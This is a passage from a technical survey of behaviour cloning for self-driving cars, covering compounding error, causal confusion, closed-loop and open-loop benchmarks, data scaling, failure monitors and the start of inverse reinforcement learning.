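The extra cost of plain cloning provably grows only in proportion to $T$, not exponentially, if the expert's states are spread densely enough around the usual path and the expert's actions correct disturbances. Random noise in the expert's actions is one way to create this spread, so the theorem supports DART. It also suggests why drivers who wander around the lane centre provide more useful training data than a program that never leaves it.

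### Fixing the policy instead of the data

Researchers have also recently looked for policies that limit how fast errors grow. Cao and Xie analyse quantisation, which divides steering angles into a fixed number of steps so that exact matches become possible. Steps of one degree can leave an error of up to half a degree at every decision, however many drives the training set contains. They prove that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with $T$, for example in proportion to $T$ or $T^2$, if disturbances die away and the policy changes gradually from state to state.

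Another approach is action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before looking again. In experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues on one of their hard problems, the cloned policy's error on recordings fell throughout training while its closed-loop error rose. Chunking avoided the exponential growth in error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more varied data as remedies for the same problem.

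In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that much of the benefit of chunking can be explained more simply by the policy acting on older observations. On 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did as well as chunking, or better. Part of the reason is that the human demonstrators' actions were easier to predict from what they had seen ten steps earlier than from what they saw at that moment.

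Acting on old observations would be riskier for a car than for a robot arm. At ten decisions a second and 72 km/h, a chunk of eight actions takes the car 16 metres before it uses a new image, which is too far if a pedestrian steps out. Chunking also depends on disturbances dying away between observations. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured how errors spread from individual states and found that clearly stable states were uncommon. It recommends training policies explicitly on deviations they must recover from, as Bansal and colleagues did with their altered trajectories.

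## Why does more driving data not always cure the failures?

In January 2017 NVIDIA demonstrated PilotNet on a closed course at CES, a consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. The team tuned the network with recordings from the course itself. It set up the demonstration just before Christmas, during an unusually rainy spell, and the car drove worse when the sun came out. As the show approached, the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. According to Bojarski and colleagues, the team retrained the network on site with recordings that included different lighting and objects around the course, and the car then drove well throughout the show.

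A driver doesn't need a banner to stay in a lane, but the network may have been steering partly by the fencing, as one of Pomerleau's networks steered by a ditch. The team did not report testing this. Either way, more hours on the same wet course with the same fencing would have added very little. Recordings with different light and fencing fixed the problem.

### A cue that works only in the recordings

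Causal confusion occurs when a model learns to rely on a cue that accompanies the driver's action in the data but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds in every thirty, and the camera records ten frames a second. A brake light visible to the camera comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on makes two mistakes in every 300 frames, one when the driver starts to brake and one just after the driver releases the pedal, so it agrees with the driver 99.3% of the time. When the network drives the car, it never brakes, because the light stays off until the car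 brakes.

An open-loop test doesn't reveal that the network relies on the dashboard's brake light, because the light also comes on during braking in the held-out recordings. Hiding the dashboard would make the network drive better, even though it would have less information.

De Haan and colleagues describe the observation as a set of variables $X$, only some of which cause the driver's action $A$. The others can still correlate with the action, because the previous moment influences both. Behaviour cloning learns $p(A\mid X)$, the probability of an action given the recorded $X$. A policy that drives for itself needs $p(A\mid do(X))$, the probability of the action if somebody set $X$ from outside. For example, if a passenger switched the dashboard light on by hand, the driver would not brake.

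To test whether extra information does harm, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on five standard problems. These were a car that must rock its way out of a valley, a simulated one-legged robot and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each pair, one policy also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the policies reached almost zero error on held-out examples.

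Policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but also the lower score in play.

De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But it needed more interventions, an average of 2.9 against 1.3, and had more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so that difference is uncertain.

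Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is the right name for these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some attribute them to covariate shift, the drift into unfamiliar states that also produces compounding error. The explanations overlap because the dashboard light becomes misleading only once the policy's own braking controls it. But the policy learns which cue to use from a correlation in the recordings, and more recordings with the same correlation can't correct that choice.

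### Finding the real causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one policy that can work with any subset of the variables. For each training example, a program hides a random selection of variables and gives the network a list of the hidden ones. The recordings alone can't show which subset contains the true causes, so the program has to either let the policy act with different subsets and compare the total scores, or ask an expert for the right action in states where the policy's choices vary most between subsets.

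For Pong, another network first compressed each image into 30 numbers. These have about a billion possible subsets, too many to try, so the program separately estimated how much each number contributed to the score. It correctly kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number printed on the image. On the valley and robot problems, the method recovered most of the lost performance after tens of attempts. When it could query the expert, it also did better than DAgger, which needed hundreds of queries on the valley problem and tens of thousands on the robot problem to reach similar scores.

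De Haan and colleagues' method depends on separating the observation into meaningful variables, and asking an expert did not work on the Atari games. They did not try the method on driving. A car that tried out different subsets of the variables would sometimes ignore pedestrians, so it would have to do this in a simulator.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a narrower problem, in which a policy that sees past observations learns to repeat its previous action. Because the misleading cue is known in advance, the policy can learn from recordings alone. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each such shortcut has so far needed its own fix, unless engineers use DAgger, which is general but resource-intensive.

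### Testing cloned drivers in traffic

In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues built NoCrash, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, to measure how well cloned policies drive in traffic. The demonstrator program drove in the middle of its lane at 35 km/h and slowed to about 15 km/h for turns. It slowed for pedestrians less than 15 metres away, stopped for those within 5 metres, and never changed lanes or overtook.

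The cloned network trained on 10 hours of driving in one simulated town with 2.9 km of road. The test had 25 journeys at each of three traffic levels, in the training town and in a smaller town new to the network. Two of the six kinds of weather were also new. A journey failed if the car ran out of time or had a collision above a set force. Running a red light counted as a failure only if it led to a collision.

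The table gives the percentage of successful journeys, averaged over three runs. In the 2017 network, a route command selects a branch. The 2019 networks have many more layers, and one also learned to predict the car's speed.

| Network | Training town: empty | Regular traffic | Dense traffic | New town and weather: empty | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | 79 | 60 | 21 | 24 | 13 | 2 |
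| 2019, without speed prediction | 92 | 72 | 28 | 66 | 54 | 13 |
| 2019, with speed prediction | 97 | 83 | 42 | 90 | 56 | 24 |

The best network lost only 7 percentage points when it moved from the empty training town to an empty new town with new weather, but it lost 55 points when dense traffic was added to the training town. Its main weakness was therefore reacting to many moving vehicles and pedestrians rather than finding its way along unfamiliar streets. Competing methods that used additional training information also did badly in dense traffic.

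Codevilla and colleagues trained neural networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, four times for each amount. In most conditions 10 hours gave the best results, especially in dense traffic and in the new town and weather. All the recordings came from the same short road network, and even at an average of 10 km/h, 100 hours would cover each stretch about 345 times. The neural networks also reacted better to the car models and colours that appeared most often in the training data.

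The result is good evidence that repetition adds little, but it doesn't show that 100 hours from a hundred towns would also have been no better than 10.

### The car that would not restart

Some journeys failed because the car stopped and never set off again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. They counted a failure as an inertia problem if the car stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

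A driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light produces 300 frames at ten frames a second, and the car stays still in all but the last. A network that always predicts that a stationary car will stay still is right in 99.7% of them. It can make this prediction from the car's speed, which is one of its inputs, without using the traffic light. Extra recordings contain more waits of the same kind, so this shortcut stays just as accurate. In the experiments, the proportion of journeys that failed because the car stopped and did not move off again rose with the amount of training data.

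Removing the speed input would remove the shortcut, but the network needs the car's speed to control acceleration and braking, and a single image doesn't show it. Codevilla and colleagues instead kept the speed input and trained the image-processing layers to predict the car's speed as an additional task. To do so, these layers have to detect things that affect a driver's speed, such as free space ahead, bends and traffic lights. The network can then use these cues as well as the speed input to control the car.

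The table shows that this raised success on empty roads in the new town from 66% to 90%, but made almost no difference in regular traffic there. Some cars still failed to restart.

Curing inertia, in which a car stops too much, can raise the collision rate by making the car less cautious. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues therefore judged planners by the sum of the two failure rates. Their system compresses an overhead view of the scene into 128 numbers and chooses the next speed using only the two whose past values help to predict the car's speed. In the CARLA simulator, it had more than 75% fewer inertia failures and more than 30% fewer collisions than earlier planners.

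This way of choosing causes still relies on prediction, so it identifies the true causes only if the data include everything that might affect the speed. If the data left out the brake pedal's position, the dashboard light would probably pass the test, because the light helps to predict that the car will slow down.

Networks trained on the same data can drive differently. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. One was more likely to rear-end other vehicles. The other crashed less but often stopped when there was no danger, and ran out of time more often.

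Over 12 training runs, the estimated variation in the success rate was 23% on empty roads, 26% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. Starting from a network that had already learned to classify photographs reduced these figures to 4%, 12% and 38%. Dense traffic was the hardest condition and also the least predictable, so comparing two networks that have each been trained only once can be misleading.

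### Good scores without looking at the road

Planners can also use the car's speed as a shortcut to a good benchmark score. The usual planning test on nuScenes, a public collection of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, is open-loop. It measures the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a network that used no camera or lidar data. Its input was 21 numbers representing the car's last four positions and headings, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The network had about 283,000 weights, slightly more than the 2016 PilotNet. Its average error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 metres for VAD, the most accurate camera-based planner in the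 comparison.

The car's motion is such a good predictor because it reflects what the driver has already decided, as do the past positions in ChauffeurNet's training data. The command reveals even more, because Zhai and colleagues, following common practice, set it according to whether the recorded car moved more than two metres to one side over the next three seconds. Adding the command reduced the error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

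The camera-based VAD collided less often, in 0.14% of the test samples against 0.19%, but the difference is only two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues describe their network as an impractical toy that could not drive on a real road.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment without the past positions. They also measured how often the planned path touched a kerb, which the usual test does not measure.

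| Planner | Cameras | Own motion | Average error | Paths that touch a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 1.9% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 3.8% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| Motion-only network | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| Straight on at the current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 8.6% |

The motion-only network has the lowest average error in the table, and driving straight on at the current speed has a lower average error than both camera-based planners when they have no information about the car's motion. The main reason is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead. On the kerb measure, both versions of UniAD rank ahead of the motion-only network, and driving straight on comes last by a wide margin.

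Li and colleagues also altered VAD's inputs. When they replaced the camera images with blank ones, its object detection collapsed but its planned paths hardly changed. When they set the speed input to 100 metres per second, the paths became absurd. Planners that use the car's motion still need this kind of check. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) tests how strongly planners depend on the speed input by altering it on nuScenes and two newer benchmarks.

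In the closed-loop tests of *DriveE2E*, the motion-only network from Zhai and colleagues succeeded on only 1% of its runs. It also had the largest open-loop error in that benchmark, because the scenes are more varied than those in nuScenes. The benchmark's developers conclude that open-loop tests are still informative when the scenes are difficult and diverse, but they consider closed-loop tests essential. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) also blames the choice of test data and measures, and notes that open-loop tests are a much quicker way to develop a planner. The point about test data seems right for the motion-only network, because harder scenes expose a planner that ignores the road.

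### What larger datasets improved

These findings come from small or repetitive datasets, and companies have since measured what happens with far more data. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from the Chinese car maker Li Auto. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from NVIDIA, and several of the PilotNet developers worked on the paper. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from Waymo.

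| Study | Largest dataset | Open-loop error | Closed-loop simulation | Less common situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 hours | Falls steadily | Safety and comfort gains slow down | Extra examples of two rare types reduced their open-loop error by 23% and 33% |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Falls more and more slowly | No improvement after 256 hours | Lane changes improved less than lane keeping |
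| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Falls | Failures fall | One failure count for all scenes |

Zheng and colleagues trained the same kind of planner on between 10,000 and 4 million examples. Its open-loop error was proportional to $N^{-0.188}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Each doubling of the data therefore reduced the error by about 12%, and 400 times as much data reduced it to about a third.

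In closed-loop simulation, the planner's scores for following the route and making progress also rose steadily. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then more slowly from between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. Zheng and colleagues suggest that early improvements in the path prevent crashes, whereas later ones are too small to matter in most situations. The score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly, which they attribute partly to causal confusion and to the lack of an explicit penalty for breaking a rule. They used 1,300 recordings for the open-loop test and 100 for the simulation, and acknowledge that the two sets were not fully matched, so some of the difference between the open-loop and simulation results may come from the choice of scenes.

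Another experiment tested whether the kind of data matters more than the amount. Researchers kept the total at 2 million examples but replaced less than 1% of them with more examples of two types of scene that the planner handled badly. Increasing the number of lane changes onto a side road from 4,972 to 21,836 reduced the error in those scenes by 33%. Increasing the number of examples of joining a main road from a side road from 643 to 2,569 reduced the error by 23%. If the general trend applied to the first type, the same 33% improvement would take about eight times as much data of every kind.

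Another experiment left two types of scene out of training: passing an obstacle on a highway and queuing to turn. With 50,000 training examples, the planner made larger errors in these scenes than in similar scenes it had trained on, but with 2 million most of the gap closed. The planner had apparently combined highway driving with what it had learned about passing obstacles at low speed. Both experiments were open-loop, so they show that the planned paths were closer to the human ones, but not that the car would have crashed less.

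Naumann and colleagues trained a simpler network to turn a camera image into a three-second path. They kept the training and test regions geographically separate and left out the car's past positions because these would have revealed too much about its future. In 91.8% of the data the car was keeping to its lane, in 5.2% it was turning and in 3% it was changing lanes. For the smaller of their two networks, the open-loop error followed the curve

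$$e(x)=0.543+1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

where $x$ is the number of hours and $e$ is the error at the end of the path, relative to its value with 16 hours of data. At 8,192 hours the second term is only about 0.04, so even unlimited data would reduce the error by no more than about 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement about 273,000. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with only about 3,000 hours, so part of the limit came from the network's size.

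Lane keeping gained the most from additional data. Even with 8,192 hours, the average error at the end of the path was 1.54 metres for lane changes and 1.73 for turns, compared with 0.88 for lane keeping. But lane changes and turns are ordinary manoeuvres, only less frequent than lane keeping, so these errors don't measure how well the network handles a much rarer event such as a pedestrian on a motorway.

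In closed-loop tests in a detailed simulator, on two highway scenes with little traffic, the car drove farther before leaving the road as training data increased to 256 hours, but beyond that the distance stayed at about 1 km. Making the training images look more like the simulator's did not help, nor did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path. Naumann and colleagues attribute the limit partly to states that the recordings don't cover, and recommend adding examples of how to return to the lane centre. PilotNet, which trained on shifted and rotated views, averaged about 500 km between failures in 2020. The tests were too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that the network was limited more by a lack of recovery examples than by too few hours of data.

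Errors in the data can also cause a plateau. Bojarski and colleagues often saw PilotNet's performance level off as the training set grew. They could check whether the network was too small by enlarging it, but they often traced the plateau to corrupt training data. Each time they corrected a fault, performance rose again and then levelled off at a higher value.

Waymo's study provides the strongest evidence that greater scale improves closed-loop driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks of different sizes to predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds. The input was a list of roads, traffic lights and moving objects from a perception system, not camera images. They then briefly trained the best networks further to follow a route.

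In simulation, each network drove in 30-second runs among other road users that either repeated their recorded movements or reacted to the car. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training computation increased. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found a weak link between open-loop and closed-loop results because those studies compared planners with different designs. Their own study kept the design fixed and changed only the scale.

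However, the computation, the size of the network and the number of examples all increased together. With ten times as much computation, the best choice was a network about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the additional data. The failure count also combines collisions with runs in which the car was only slower or faster than the human, so it could fall even if collisions didn't.

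Baniodeh and colleagues say that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates their data. They suggest this may be why the best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, and why they needed far more data to learn uncommon manoeuvres. They leave open whether choosing harder scenes would let a network learn as much from less data. Zheng and colleagues' targeted additions suggest that it would, at least by the open-loop measure. Recent benchmarks of rare scenes test this more directly.

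## Can a driving network tell that a scene is unfamiliar?

A cloned network outputs a steering command or a path for every image, with no indication of whether the training data contained anything similar. *RoG-DAgger* reports that when another vehicle completely blocks a simulated road, a situation missing from the training scenarios, SimLingo often keeps its speed and hits the vehicle. A separate warning signal might let the car slow down or call for help, and researchers have been looking for one since ALVINN.

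### Rebuilding the camera image

Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, gave ALVINN's network a second task in 1992. Besides its 30 steering outputs, the network had 960 extra outputs, one for each point in the camera image. The method worked as follows:

1. While a person drove for about three minutes, backpropagation trained the network both to match the driver's steering and to reproduce the camera image on the extra outputs.
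2. On a new stretch of road, the network produced a steering direction and a rebuilt image.
3. A program calculated the correlation between the camera image $I$ and the rebuilt image $R$.
4. The reconstruction error was 1 minus this correlation. A higher error meant a less reliable steering direction.

The correlation is

$$\rho(I,R)=\frac{\overline{IR}-\bar{I}\,\bar{R}}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}$$

where bars denote averages over all the points, $\overline{IR}$ is the average of the two images multiplied point by point, and $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations. Suppose an image has only four points, with values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the network rebuilds them as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation is exactly 1, because the pattern is right and only the brightness is wrong. Pomerleau chose correlation for this reason, since overall brightness and contrast could differ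 between the two images even on a familiar road.

The rebuilt image contains only what passes through the hidden layer, which had about five units. That is too few to describe an arbitrary image of 960 points, but enough to describe images that differ in only a few ways. Images of a single-lane road differ mainly in where the road lies and which way it points, so training makes the hidden units represent those properties. No unit represents a fork or a second lane, so when the image contains one, the rebuilt image looks much less like the original.

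Pomerleau tested the method on a quarter of a mile (400 metres) of road that began as a one-lane path and became a two-lane street. The steering error at each point was the difference between the network's curve and a person's. Along the route, this error had a correlation of 0.92 with the reconstruction error. Both errors rose when the road changed, and this change probably accounts for much of the correlation. The test is therefore better evidence that the method can detect a new type of road than that it can rank images of the same type of road by difficulty.

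The system used the reconstruction error to set the van's speed, driving faster when the error was low. If a map showed an intersection ahead, a sudden rise in the error indicated that the van had reached it. The system also ran several networks at once, each trained on a different type of road, and steered with the one that had the lowest error. If every network had a high error, none suited the road. With this arrangement, the Navlab drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph (48 km/h).

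Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small hidden layer and the narrow range of training situations. A network with a larger hidden layer, or one trained on many types of road, may reconstruct an unfamiliar image quite well and still steer wrongly. The 2016 PilotNet passed more values to its fully connected layers than there were pixels in ALVINN's image, and its training data was far more varied. Reconstruction is still used, but on different inputs. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025), for example, reconstructs a compressed internal description of the scene instead of the camera image.

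### Disagreement among several networks

In 2020, Filos and colleagues compared the outputs of several networks with the same design, each trained on a different random resampling of the same demonstrations. The networks tend to agree on scenes that the demonstrations cover well, because they have all fitted similar examples. Training does not force them to agree on unfamiliar scenes.

Each network $k$ gives a probability density $q_k(y\mid x)$ that the expert would follow trajectory $y$ after observing $x$. The measure of disagreement is the variance of its logarithm across the networks:

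$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\ln q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

Their planner, robust imitative planning, also uses the networks to choose a trajectory. It can pick the trajectory with the highest average score across the networks or the one whose lowest score is highest, and in both cases it adds a term for how close the trajectory ends to the goal. The table gives invented scores for three trajectories. A higher score (closer to zero) means the expert would be more likely to drive that way.

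| Trajectory | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4 | −9 | 12.7 |
| B | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |
| C | −9 | −1 | −8 | −6 | −9 | 12.7 |

Used alone, network 1 would choose A and network 2 would choose C. A has the best average, although network 3 gives it a very low probability. The worst-case rule selects B, which has neither a high nor a very low probability under any network.

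Filos and colleagues tested this planner on CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. All the planners learned from a program driving in one town, then drove on hills, roundabouts and turns that were not right angles, which that town did not have. Each route had ten trials. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns (7 routes) | Hills (4 routes) | Roundabouts (5 routes) |
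|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with route commands | 66 | 60 | 20 |
| One network that scores trajectories | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Several networks, best average | 84 | 98 | 38 |
| Several networks, best worst case | 87 | 88 | 42 |

The improvement on unusual turns is within the margin of error, but the improvements on hills and roundabouts are larger. The best planner still failed on more than half of the roundabout trips. Learning by Cheating, a 2019 method that had completed almost every trip in an ordinary second town, succeeded on only 8% of the roundabout trips.

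To see whether disagreement could serve as a warning, the researchers collected 50 scenes that led to a crash for each method and measured the method's uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The variance across networks was a useful indicator, but a single network's likelihood for its chosen trajectory was not, because a network can assign a high likelihood to a bad trajectory.

In an extended version, AdaRIP, an expert provides a trajectory when the variance is above a threshold. The car follows it, and the networks are updated with the new example. This resembles DAgger, but the expert is needed only when the networks disagree. Success on the hardest tasks rose as the expert provided more trajectories. Filos and colleagues acknowledged that the updates could make the networks forget earlier skills and the method needed many examples. They set the threshold to allow a chosen proportion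 of missed crashes, which doesn't limit how often the expert would be called on unnecessarily.

These planners are now several generations old, and general-purpose measures of uncertainty have done less well on newer ones. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to produce varied outputs. They measured how often a plan that led to a collision was rated riskier than a safe one, where chance is 50%. For the planner UniAD, dropout scored 64% on recorded drives and 50% in a simulator. Five copies of UniAD, combined with a hand-written collision rule, scored 82% on the recorded drives. For another planner, VAD, five copies with the rule did no better than one copy with the rule.

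### From unfamiliar scenes to likely failures

An unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily dangerous, and a planner can crash in a familiar one. For example, a car may safely pass a kind of roadside statue that was absent from its training data. Some recent monitors still score unfamiliarity directly, while others try to predict failure. One of the first kind, in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), compresses the planner's internal values to 128 numbers, fits a probability distribution to those from the training scenes, and treats an improbable set of numbers as a sign of an unfamiliar scene.

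*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that scores thousands of candidate trajectories. The researchers sorted a sample of these into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and calculated the entropy of the scores, which is 0 if one direction has the whole score and 1.61 if all five have equal shares. They treated an entropy above 0.8 as a warning. Xiong and colleagues instead trained a small network, RiskMonitor, to estimate whether a planned path will come within a metre of anyone, using the planner's internal values and its predictions of other road users' paths.

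Liang, Lou and colleagues (*SRP*, 2026) also read a planner's internal values, but used a linear formula to predict whether the car would crash, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route in the next two seconds. Marques, Fang and colleagues (*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2026) drew the planned path on the camera image and used a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to judge whether the path was safe.

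| Study | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sima and colleagues | 63% of frames where the planner failed | About 24% of the other frames |
| Xiong and colleagues, strict threshold | 34–54% of collision episodes | One every 2 minutes |
| Xiong and colleagues, looser threshold | 71–84% of collision episodes | One every 30 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 50–73% of failures | Up to 5% of frames |
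| Marques and colleagues | 88–90% of paths that led to a collision | 45–52% of safe paths |

The studies define failure differently, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The 24% is calculated from the detection rate and overall accuracy that Sima and colleagues reported. Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds for their figures in the table using the test routes, which makes those figures somewhat optimistic. With thresholds fixed in advance, their monitor detected 44% of one planner's failures, compared with 60% for a simple check on how much the plan changed from moment to moment.

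In Marques and colleagues' results, detection depended heavily on the threshold. Without calibration, their two vision-language models flagged only 5% and 39% of the paths that led to a collision, with false alarms on less than 2% of safe paths. The researchers then used labelled examples to set thresholds that should miss no more than 10% of unsafe paths, giving more weight to examples that resembled the current scene. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that the examples and the new scenes come from the same distribution, but a truly unfamiliar scene comes from a different one. The miss rate on new scenarios was still close to the target, but all the scenarios belonged to three families (hard braking, pedestrians on the road and a wall), so the test gives little evidence about other hazards.

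A monitor that reads a planner's internal values can miss what the planner misses. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, 11% to 21% of collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. With UniAD as the planner, the monitors caught few of these collisions at a 10% false-alarm rate.

Requiring a warning to persist removes many false alarms. In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, *LSRE* (2025) reduced them from 8.3% to 1.0% of frames by filtering the signal over time, although this can delay real warnings. The monitor in *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) raised two false alarms in just under six minutes of recorded city driving. It raised more on highway recordings outside the conditions it was calibrated for. Its developers traced these to errors in perceiving the scene, so a monitor can itself make mistakes in unfamiliar scenes.

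One false alarm every two minutes would be intolerable in everyday driving. *BATON* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) recorded real drives with driver-assistance systems and tested models that predict when the driver will take over. At one false alarm an hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers. Its inputs included the driver's steering and pedal movements, so it mostly recognised takeovers that had already begun. Without those signals, models caught at most 2%. People also take over for reasons unrelated to danger, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well a system could predict its own failures.

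### What a car can do with a warning

The simplest response to a warning is to brake. Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to UniAD in a simulator of dangerous encounters, where a warning made the car brake to a standstill. The overall collision rate fell from 64% to 24%. With a stationary obstacle it fell from 37% to 1%, but with an oncoming vehicle only from 85% to 56%, because stopping doesn't get the car out of the way. Every scenario was dangerous, so the test couldn't measure the harm from stopping unnecessarily.

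In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 trajectories at each moment and made the car brake when the trajectories' speeds differed too much. On one benchmark this reduced collisions from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but more trips ran out of time and the overall score didn't improve.

Sima and colleagues replaced the planned path with a cautious one whenever the entropy was too high. The safety scores rose, but the progress score fell from 86.5 to 8.2 out of 100. The failure test implied warnings on about 30% of frames, which could not have lowered the average that far, so the cautious path probably took over more often. When they instead used the uncertainty to slightly adjust the planner's weights, progress stayed at 85.9 and the overall score rose from 90.3 to 92.6.

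Even a correct warning can come too late. For the failures that Liang and colleagues' monitor detected, the first warning came on average 1.4 to 1.7 seconds before the failure, depending on the planner. Suppose a car gets 1.5 seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle and brakes immediately at 6 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the car is 21 metres from the obstacle and needs 16 metres to stop. At 100 km/h, it is 42 metres away and needs 64, so it hits the obstacle at about 59 km/h.

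Handing over to a person takes longer. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes a takeover in which the driver pressed the brake about one second after the prompt, in a study that gave drivers 4 to 10 seconds' notice. If the driver in the 50 km/h example took a second to react, the car would hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h.

Detecting an unfamiliar scene could give an earlier warning than predicting a crash, because fog or roadworks are often visible well before the car makes a mistake. But the warning would be less specific, and stopping for every unfamiliar scene would be impractical. Pomerleau's speed control suggests slowing the car gradually instead as the scene becomes less familiar. A false alarm would then cause only a short delay, and halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

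## How does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning recover a driver's costs?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the costs a driver was trading off, but recordings never fully determine those costs. Maximum-entropy IRL handles this by adding as few assumptions as possible beyond the recordings.

### Many costs explain the same driving

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, considered the easiest case, in which the observer knows exactly what an agent does in every situation and the agent always acts optimally. Even then, many cost functions explain the behaviour. For example, if every situation has the same cost, anything the driver does is optimal.

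In the lorry example from the first section, speed and jerk weights of (1, 1), (100, 1) and (1, 0) would all lead a driver to overtake. With weights of (0, 0), overtaking and staying behind are equally good.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the costs under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Doubling every cost also doubles the margin, so the method needs a limit on their size. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add that limit, along with an optional penalty that favours cost functions with few non-zero values. The margin rule picks a single answer, but it assumes the driver's choice was much better than the alternatives, when it may have been only slightly better.

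### Matching the driver's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a car can drive as well as the demonstrator without anyone finding the demonstrator's true costs. They assumed that the cost is a weighted sum of known features. The expected cost of a policy $\pi$ is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $\mu(\pi)$ lists the expected total of each feature when the policy drives, with later moments counting for less. If $\mu_E$ is the same list for the driver, then

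$$\left|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E\right|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. If a policy's features match the driver's exactly, the right-hand side is zero and the two have the same expected cost, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng find such policies as follows:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its expected features.
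2. Find the weights under which the driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

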